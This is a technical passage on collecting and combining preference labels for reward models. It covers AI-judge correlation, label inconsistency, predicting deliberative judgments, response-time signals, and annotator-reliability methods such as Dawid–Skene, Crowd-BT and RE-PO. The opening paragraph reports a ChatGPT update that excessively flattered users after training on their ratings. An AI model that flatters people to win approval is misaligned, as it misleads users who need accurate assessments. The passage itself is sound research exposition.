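Flattery is likely to be a bigger problem in ratings from users than in ratings from crowd workers, because the user is the one being flattered. Someone who asks for an opinion on their business plan may rate praise above an accurate list of its flaws, while a stranger rating the same exchange has less at stake. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. The update's training had relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

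Annotators' response times can also be uninformative. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response time could measure preference strength at no extra cost. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on MultiPref and got poor results, probably because the annotators were also writing justifications and filling in other ratings. Using the level of agreement among the four annotators instead raised a reward model's score on a standard test by three percentage points.

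### What averaging can do

Combining several labels works very well if their errors are independent. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least three are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine judges, it is right 90% of the time. If all five judges share a bias that leads them to make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and paying for the other four adds no accuracy.

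Real sources fall in between. Suppose that 20% of comparisons contain something that fools every judge, such as a fluent false claim, and that each judge is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%.

AI judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the scores of three AI judges from different companies had correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 with each other, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 between people. The higher correlations might mean only that the AI judges were less noisy. But if judges and people were measuring the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about 0.76, the geometric mean of the average correlation between judges and the average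 between people. The reported correlations between judges and people were lower, at roughly 0.59 to 0.70, so the judges had something in common that the people did not share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, together they carry about as much information as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

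independent judges. Kohli ran nine models from seven developers on 1,000 comparisons with known right answers. The average correlation was 0.44, so n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0. However large the panel grew, the formula would never give more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The panel's majority vote was 92.7% accurate, while the best single judge was 95.5% accurate. If the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote would have reached 99.5%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy didn't help. Using only the best judge would have been cheaper and more accurate, but identifying that judge requires a trusted set.

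Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. On another of Kohli's tests, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, measured against the majority answer of 100 people, which may sometimes have been wrong itself. Kohli estimates that groups of people carry the information of four to six independent votes on such items. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

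Models share errors partly because they are built in similar ways. Developers train on much the same public text, and many use labels from the same few strong models, which can pass one model's mistakes on to many others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, which makes it harder to assemble a panel of accurate judges that make different errors.

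Using judges from different model families lowers their correlation only slightly. In Kohli's sentence test, the average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with a different type of AI system built to make decisions. Possible causes include overly literal reading, common training data and a tendency to avoid top marks, but the study couldn't separate them. Some of the errors may not be errors, since the human raters disagreed on some items.

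### Labels that may record no preference

So far we have assumed that each label records, more or less accurately, a preference the person already has. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that some labels have no settled preference behind them. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion, and had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later psychologists found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a "90% survival rate" attracts more support than a "10% mortality rate".

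If this happens in preference labelling, averaging may not remove the error. Random answers from people with no opinion cancel out, although they cost money and add no information. But preferences that people form on the spot can lean the same way for everyone who sees the same wording, and the average then reflects the wording as much as the people's views.

The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone gave the same model's identical answers to the same message scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no real attitude behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87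 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If these findings hold, inconsistency makes the combined labels more permissive as well as noisier.

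The examples are striking, but they don't show how common the problem is. The researchers picked the 44 cases because the scores differed, then sorted them by their own judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about such content, so a rating of a greeting almost automatically counted as having no real preference behind it. Carelessness with a slider would produce the same scores. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still rate a greeting absent-mindedly.

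The broader figures are also questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues first identified 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, but in about half of them the two answers were different, which is a good reason to give different scores. In PluriHarms they measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy. By this measure, someone who separates mild requests from serious ones looks less consistent than someone who rates them all as terrible. In a simulation with panels of five, keeping only the more consistent annotators reversed 17 verdicts, but keeping only the *less* consistent ones reversed 11, so much of the effect may come from changing who is on the panel.

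Scores are also less stable than comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another, and people's rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs. A person may rate an answer 87 one day and 54 the next, yet prefer it to the alternative both times. But ratings can be quite steady when the question is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again after a delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

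Comparisons can be inconsistent too, as the 68% repetition rate after three days shows. A Bradley–Terry model can represent someone who chooses A three times out of four as having a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable. They object that the formula treats a weak preference, a coin toss and a reaction to the wording as the same thing. More labels help with a weak preference, but a reaction to the wording calls for a better question. Someone with no opinion yet might form one after an hour of thought, so a target judgment could exist even though the quick label gives no information about it. Whether removing inconsistent labels produces a better reward model is still untested.

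Showing annotators some items twice is a cheap way to check their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeats reveal random answers, but they don't catch an annotator who consistently interprets the question differently from the buyer, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive".

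## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" can still supply useful labels if someone works out how those labels relate to the judgment the buyer wants. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this for online discussions, which he called *virtual moderation*. A forum's one trusted moderator can't read every comment, so she judges a small number of them, and a model learns to predict what she would have decided about the rest, mainly from ordinary users' votes.

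Most sites promote whatever gets the most upvotes, or train a model to predict upvotes, so they inherit any bias the voters share. Christiano's design instead uses votes only as evidence about what the moderator would decide, so the model can learn to correct for the voters' biases.

For example, suppose the moderator would keep half of all comments. Ann upvotes 80% of the comments the moderator would keep and 30% of those she would hide. Bob enjoys insults, so he upvotes only 20% of the comments she would keep but 60% of those she would hide. Both downvote everything else. An upvote from Ann then multiplies the odds that the moderator would keep a comment by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. An upvote from Bob multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, while a downvote from him doubles them. If both upvote a comment, the odds are 0.89, which is a 47% chance that the moderator would keep it. If Ann upvotes and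 Bob downvotes, the chance is 84%. A simple vote count would rank the comment they both upvoted higher. Bob's votes are informative because he disagrees with the moderator consistently.

This calculation assumes that Ann and Bob err independently, and that both have voted on enough moderated comments for the model to estimate those percentages. The moderator also has to judge a representative sample of comments. If she reads only the comments that people report, the model learns what votes mean on reported comments, and votes may mean something else on other comments. Christiano's design relied mostly on votes because the models of 2016 were poor at judging a comment from its text. A current language model could use both the votes and the text.

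Coppola (2020), in *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale*, made the same choice for large platforms, predicting the editorial team's labels from users' labels. When a forum has several moderators, they won't always agree. *Venire* (2024), a system for Reddit, predicts how each moderator would rule and sends cases with predicted disagreement to a panel.

### The Oxford and Ought experiment

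Moderating a comment may take a minute, but researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organization, wanted to predict judgments that take much longer. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a single label could take up to five hours of thinking and research. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting experiment, which used people's own quick guesses as data for predicting their slower judgments.

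The experiment had two tasks. In *Fermi comparisons*, people estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They weren't allowed to look anything up in this task, but they could search the web in the political task, where they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. The correct answers for the political statements came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization.

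People gave each answer as a probability and could revise it twice. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 for a medium one and another 180 for a slow one. On political statements, the corresponding times were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People therefore gave their slow answer after at most about four minutes on Fermi questions and eight on political statements, and they could finish early.

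In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, the researchers couldn't find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort without also tempting people to look up the answers to the Fermi questions, so they turned to volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. They eventually collected over 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, covering 2,379 Fermi questions and 1,769 political statements.

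The models had to predict the slow answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Their score was the mean squared error:

error = average of (slow answer − predicted slow answer)²

The researchers had a slow answer for every fast one, so they simulated a tight budget by *masking*, or hiding labels from the models during training. Under heavy masking, 3% of the training examples kept their slow answer, another 7% kept the fast and medium answers, and 90% kept only the fast one.

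Several of the models used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar people. The simpler versions treated a person's 15-second and four-minute judgments as coming from two different users, so the quick guesses became another source of cheap data, much like another forum user's votes. A Bayesian regression instead pooled all the answers to a question, regardless of who gave them, and estimated how answers change with time to think.

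| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, heavy masking | Political, all slow labels | Political, heavy masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural version | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
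| Always answering 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Knowing the truth, assuming full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Knowing the truth, predicting the average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The gains were small. Under heavy masking, the lowest squared error on Fermi questions was 0.112, compared with 0.138 for always answering 50%. On political statements, it was 0.127, compared with 0.137. In square-root terms, the typical miss fell from 37 percentage points to 33 on Fermi questions and from 37 to 36 on political statements.

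The models needed few slow labels to get most of these gains. With 97% of the slow labels hidden, matrix factorization kept 72% of its advantage over guessing 50% on Fermi questions and 77% on political statements. But fast and slow answers were often alike, so hiding the slow ones removed less information than it would on a harder task.

The experiment was also a weak test of how well a person's fast answer predicts their own slow one. To keep training and test data separate, the researchers removed the person's medium answer to every question in the test, and removed the fast answer 80% of the time. Most predictions therefore relied on other people's answers to the question and the same person's answers to other questions.

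The last two rows of the table show how much knowing the correct answers would have helped. Predicting that everyone would be right with complete confidence did far worse than guessing 50%, because people are seldom that sure. If someone gives a true statement a probability of 0.6, that prediction has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the 50% guess. Predicting people's average answer to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied, worked much better. It beat every model on political statements, so a model that could check facts would have helped there. On Fermi questions, the Bayesian regression with all the slow labels did better than this method, presumably because it had learned which questions people find hard or get wrong.

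### The dataset's problems, then and now

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unsuitable for testing such methods, partly because people's slow answers were only slightly better than their fast ones. They recommended tasks that need more research and where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. Using language models doesn't solve this problem, which depends on the choice of task and on people's willingness to use the time. For example, many of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment probably skimmed.

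The researchers also couldn't separate differences between people from noise. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the top two thirds of participants on Fermi questions may all have been equally skilled. With so few answers per person, a model can't learn whose quick guesses to trust. One response to noise is to drop the unclear cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by testing its models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better. That makes the test more reliable, but it leaves out the close cases where extra thought might matter most.

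Evans and colleagues also suggested collecting richer answers than a single probability, which language models make much easier. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people spent about 18 minutes discussing their values with a chatbot, which used the conversation to build a personal reward model. In a study of moral dilemmas, the personal models predicted people's labels 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline. The study had only nine participants, who took an average of 14 seconds per label, so it doesn't show that the method predicts slow judgments.

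The remaining problem was that the 2018 models had fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few to learn from a question's wording what makes it hard. Language models have largely solved this problem for Fermi questions, which need only general knowledge and arithmetic. Political fact-checking has proved harder. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models on up to 12,306 PolitiFact claims and found that they needed evidence selected for them, even when they could reason at length and search the web. Newer models may do better, but PolitiFact publishes its verdicts, so a fair test would have to use claims more recent than the model's training data.

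If a model can find the truth itself, there is little reason to predict what a layperson would conclude after eight minutes. Predicting slow judgments is more useful for questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a book will help somebody with their work, or which of two policies a person would support after hearing both sides. Evans and colleagues tried this by asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but got too few responses to use.

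### Predicting opinions after deliberation

Deliberative polls are a natural source of slow judgments about policy. Organizers survey a representative group, give it balanced information and time for discussion, and then repeat the survey. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially. But *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three large polls also changed places relative to one another, so adding the group's average shift to a participant's first answer predicts their final answer poorly.

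Such polls are expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can play the participants. In 2017 South Korea held a poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among people who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start and 59.2% at the end. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six models, including GPT-6-sol, each play 498 real respondents to the first survey. The researchers gave the models each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Simulated support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% at the start and from 31% to 49% after discussion. When they added each person's first answer, final support ranged from 43% to 54%, closer to the real 59.2%. But assuming that nobody would change their mind gives 57.0%, which is closer than any of the simulations.

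*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports a similar result with data from 526 American voters. After the real event, hostility towards the opposing party had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1 predicted a rise of 0.50, three other models predicted falls of 1.04 to 1.42, and DeepSeek V3 predicted almost no change. A prediction of no change would again have been closer than any model's prediction, although only marginally closer than DeepSeek's.

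The comparison is a little unfair, because the voters discussed the issues and the models only read a briefing. But the briefing can't explain all the predicted change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced it with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both predicted that hostility would fall by 0.75, more than three times the real change.

Models are also poor at predicting which arguments will change somebody's mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked reply and one unmarked. Eight models playing the original poster misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, where random guessing would misjudge half. Some of these may not be real errors, since a poster may never have read an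 unmarked reply. But the models agreed with each other much more than with the posters. People tended to find replies with new material more persuasive, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

The models in all three studies had to use general knowledge and a prompt to work out how people change their minds. Unlike the 2018 models, they weren't trained on a sample of real first and final answers. A strong language model might do much better if it could learn from everyone's fast answers and a small number of real slow ones, but these studies didn't test that.

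### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

People can make the predictions too. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting, Part 2* describes a 2019 experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research per claim. She researched eight of the ten, chosen at random. Because the forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, they had a reason to predict all ten carefully. The same method could cover 100 claims with only a few checks, although the forecasters' prizes would have to be larger.

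The average forecast of nineteen people, recruited mostly from those already interested in forecasting, scored about as well as giving a 70% probability to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving such an event 5%. Online crowd workers did no better than that, but they had less time and didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

The organizers measured value for money with a ratio:

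benefit–cost ratio = (forecasters' information gain as a share of the researcher's) / (forecasters' cost as a share of hers)

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting, Part 1* reports a ratio of about 73% for the successful group. Using all 19 forecasters cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, which implies that they supplied about 87% of the information she would have. Paying her to research every claim would therefore have been more cost-effective. The ratio for the crowd workers was negative because their average was further from her conclusions than her own three-minute guess.

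A smaller group might have been good value, because most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If every forecaster cost the same, two would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. If those two supplied half of the group's information, the ratio would be about 3.4. But the first person to forecast was usually one of the best in the group, so two forecasters picked at random would probably do worse.

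These figures come from one researcher's conclusions on eight claims, and two smaller earlier trials had produced poor predictions. Van Nostrand also saw the forecasters' sources, with the forecasters' opinions removed, before reaching her conclusions. This may have saved her time, but it also let the forecasters influence the answers they were trying to predict. The organizers did check whether her conclusions were stable. She spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, and her conclusions hardly changed.

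Good average accuracy can also hide the failures that matter. The organizers describe a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict her investment decisions. If she turns down 99 startups out of 100, a crowd that always predicts "no" is right 99% of the time but misses the one investment that could have made her money.

### Response time as a signal

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes training reward models on how quickly people choose as well as what they choose, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong.

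Researchers often describe this with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person's leaning wanders at random between two barriers, one for each answer, while also drifting towards the answer they prefer. They choose when their leaning reaches a barrier. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the speed of the drift equal to the difference between the answers' scores, d. With that paper's barriers, the probability of choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, and the average time follows from it:

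average time = (P(A) − P(B)) / (2d)

A score difference of 1.1 gives a 75% chance of choosing A and an average response time of 0.23 in the model's units, compared with 50% and 0.25 for a tie. Choices therefore distinguish the two cases easily, but response times barely do. When preferences are strong, response times are more informative than choices. Raising the score difference from 4 to 6 increases the chance of choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but cuts the average time by about 31%. If people behave like the model, response times can show how strong a clear preference is, but they help little with close comparisons.

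A fast answer can also mean that someone had nearly made up their mind before reading. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) studies a drift-diffusion model in which people start with a leaning and then gather evidence that points, on average, to the right answer. In a large enough group, the first to decide are almost always those who started closest to a decision threshold, and they choose whatever they were already leaning towards. The last to decide choose as if they had started with no bias.

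Suppose everyone starts halfway towards the wrong answer, and the drift, noise and distance to the barriers all equal 1. A person picked at random is right 46% of the time. In a very large group, the first person to answer is almost certainly wrong, while the last is right 73% of the time, the same as someone who started with no bias. Waiting removes the effect of the initial bias but doesn't improve the evidence. The result assumes that people decide independently. The effect can be strong with 100 people, but preference datasets rarely have more than a few labels per comparison, so there may be no very early or very late deciders to compare.

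Some annotators are fast because they haven't read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers and found that they often skipped the later parts. The paper suggests treating unusually fast reading as a possible sign of a poor label, and asking comprehension questions about the end of each answer. A quick choice may reflect a strong preference, an initial bias or careless reading. A method that always treats speed as a sign of a strong preference would give biased and careless labels extra influence.

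*ResponseRank*, a method that Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, makes a weaker assumption about speed. Some people are slow at everything, so it compares response times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one annotator. It ranks each group from fastest to slowest, adds an imaginary tie with a score difference of zero at the bottom, and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. If the reward model gives two comparisons score differences of s_1 and s_2 in favour of the chosen answers, the probability that the first ranks above the second and both rank above the tie is

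exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + 1) × exp(s_2) / (exp(s_2) + 1)

Score differences of 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one give a probability of 0.42. Swapping the two differences lowers the probability to 0.17, so training pushes the reward model towards larger score differences for faster choices. With one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In simulations where faster choices reflected stronger preferences, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method with 61% to 83% as much data. It didn't help when it used MultiPref's real response times. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear also gave no reliable improvement on the standard reward-model test. ResponseRank matched the ordinary method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons when it used agreement among the four annotators as the signal, but this requires several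 labels per comparison. A dataset with a simpler labelling task would be a fairer test of response time. If the same comparisons also had target judgments, researchers could check whether each annotator's fast choices were more or less accurate than their slow ones.

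## Estimating how reliable each source is

If a dataset contains target judgments, we can measure a source's reliability by how often its labels match them. Most preference datasets contain only cheap labels from sources that sometimes disagree, but we can still learn about reliability from how often the sources agree with each other. An annotator who agrees with each of her colleagues 80% of the time is probably more careful than one who agrees with them 50% of the time, as someone tossing a coin would. Several statistical methods use this idea to estimate each source's reliability and give the more reliable sources more weight.

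### The Dawid–Skene method

Most of these methods descend from one that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true answers from the answers on record. Their method treats the correct label for each item as a hidden quantity and gives each source a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the source chooses each label when A is better and when B is better. Suppose an annotator chooses A on 90% of the comparisons where A is better, but also on 50% of those where B is better. Her vote for A raises the odds that A is better by a factor of only 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while her vote for B cuts them by a factor of 5 (0.5/0.1), because she rarely chooses B when A is better.

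In a simpler version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes, each source has a single accuracy whichever answer is better. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two sources that are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are now

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

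which is a probability of 0.8. The one good source overrules the majority, and would do so until six of the weaker sources opposed it.

This calculation needs the accuracies, which nobody knows at the start. Dawid and Skene's method finds them by alternating between two steps, taking the majority label on each item as its first guess at the truth. One step fills in the confusion matrices by counting how often each source chose each label on the items that seem to favour A and on those that seem to favour B. The other step uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that A is better on each item. An item with a probability of 0.8 then counts as 0.8 of an A item and 0.2 of a B item in the next round of counting. If γ_i is the current probability for item i, source j's estimated chance of choosing A when A is better is

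(sum of γ_i over the items where j chose A) / (sum of γ_i over all the items j labelled)

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody in 1979 knew when the procedure would find the right answer, and that later work proved guarantees for some cases.

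A little algebra shows how labels can reveal accuracy without a single known answer. Two independent sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let c_12 be twice the agreement rate between sources 1 and 2, minus 1. Then

c_12 = (2p_1 − 1) × (2p_2 − 1)

where p_1 and p_2 are their accuracies. With a third source, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first is

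(2p_1 − 1)² = c_12 × c_13 / c_23

In the example, the good source agrees with each weak source 58% of the time, and the weak sources agree with each other 52% of the time. That gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so p_1 is 0.9. Just telling 52% agreement from 50% takes about 2,500 shared items, so the method works better when most sources are well above chance.

The calculation is also accurate only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the two weak sources are AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, the average that Kohli found in a panel of nine. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree 73% of the time. The same formula then estimates their accuracy at 84% and the good source's at 62%. Weighting the sources by these estimates would give the two judges the most weight and do no better than a majority vote.

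Two sources are too few to estimate each one's accuracy from their agreement alone, because one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to labels from two AI classifiers and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

Dawid–Skene also ignores the fact that some items are harder than others, so an annotator who happens to receive the hard ones looks careless. A 2009 extension called GLAD adds difficulty. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, the probability that source k labels item i correctly is

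1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × β_i))

where α_k is the source's ability and β_i is how easy the item is. A source with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β_i is 1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2. A wrong label on a hard item therefore does little to lower the source's estimated ability.

### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry formula

In preference data, the scores themselves indicate how easy a comparison is, since a large difference in quality is easier to see than a small one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set out two ways of adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. With sigmoid(z) as shorthand for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the ordinary formula is sigmoid(r_A − r_B). Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, gives annotator k a probability q_k of reporting the label that the scores imply and a probability 1 − q_k of reporting the opposite:

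P(k chooses A) = q_k × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q_k) × sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The alternative is a *trust coefficient* α_k that scales the score difference:

P(k chooses A) = sigmoid(α_k × (r_A − r_B))

The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliable annotator, as a few values show.

| Score difference in favour of A | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT with q = 0.9 | Trust coefficient of 0.5 |
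| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 98% |

Crowd-BT suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button or misread the instructions, which can happen even on the easiest pair. A trust coefficient suits annotators who miss subtle differences but notice large ones. The choice matters most when someone picks an answer that scores far lower than the other, because Crowd-BT limits the effect of a single mistake. If the gap is 8 points, the loss for that label is 8.0 in ordinary training, 4.0 with a trust coefficient of 0.5, and 2.3 with Crowd-BT, which is close to the maximum Crowd-BT allows for any one label from this annotator.

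An annotator with a positive trust coefficient tends to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and the larger the coefficient, the more consistently she does so. At zero, she chooses at random, and her labels have no effect on the scores. With a negative coefficient, she tends to prefer the *lower*-scoring answer, so training moves the scores against her labels. For example, with a coefficient of −1 and a score difference of 1.1, she chooses the higher-scoring answer only 25% of the time. Her labels are as informative as those of someone with a coefficient of 1, just as Bob's fondness for insults made his votes useful to the forum's moderator. In Crowd-BT, a q_k below 0.5 means the same thing as a negative coefficient.

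A single coefficient can't describe a chemist who judges chemistry well and law badly. Hosseini and colleagues discuss two projects that let expertise vary with the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated teachers with different specialities, but specified how expert each teacher was instead of estimating it from the labels. Czempin and colleagues (2025) estimated expertise by learning the scores together with a coefficient for each annotator that varies with the question. They assumed that no annotator was worse than chance, and used a trusted set to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Liu and colleagues describe other models in which the coefficient depends on the type of request or on the annotator's background.

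These finer estimates need many more labels. MultiPref averages about 184 labels per annotator, or about 18 per subject if they are split evenly across ten subjects. Even if every correct answer were known, an accuracy of 70% measured on 18 comparisons would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so most apparent specialities would be due to chance.

### Estimating reliability during training

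Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, and the ordinary Dawid–Skene method fails on them. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) explains that the only label on an item is also its majority label, so the method starts by treating every source as always right, and there are no other labels on the item to contradict this.

One way to estimate each worker's reliability is to train a model on everyone's labels and compare its predictions with that worker's labels. Suppose some workers are always right and the others guess. The correct labels follow a pattern that the model can learn, while the guesses don't, so the model will agree more often with the workers who are right. The next round of training gives more weight to the workers who seem reliable, which improves the model and then the estimates. This requires enough labels from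 each worker and a model that doesn't simply memorize the errors. It also works only for mistakes without a pattern. If most workers prefer longer answers, the model learns that preference too, and the method then rates those workers as reliable.

*RE-PO* applies the idea to language models, using the Crowd-BT formula inside DPO and similar training methods. Let p be the probability, according to the current model, that the chosen answer really is better, and let η be the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

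w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

If η is 0.9 and the model gives the chosen answer a 75% chance of being better, w is 0.96. If the model gives it only a 5% chance, w falls to 0.32. Ordinary training would change the score difference for this second label in proportion to 0.95. RE-PO makes the change proportional to w − p, which is 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, so the label has less than a third of its usual effect. The program re-estimates the annotator's reliability as the average of w over her labels, updating it gradually during training.

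RE-PO raised all 16 scores when tested with four training methods and two small models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. But the training datasets didn't record who gave each label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The gains must therefore have come from discounting individual labels that looked wrong, not from telling annotators apart. On MultiPref, which does identify its annotators, the gains with DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with the identities removed would show how much the identities contribute to those gains.

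The largest gain also depended on the initial guess at reliability. Mistral's win rate rose by 7 points with a starting value of 0.9, but by only 2.4 to 2.9 points with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. RE-PO's estimates tracked the true error rates closely when the researchers reversed labels at random in a test dataset. In theory, the estimates are exact if the model's probabilities are already correct, but this nearly assumes what the method is supposed to learn. A model that starts out badly wrong could treat correct labels as mistakes and reinforce its errors.

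### RGPO: confusion matrices for preference labels

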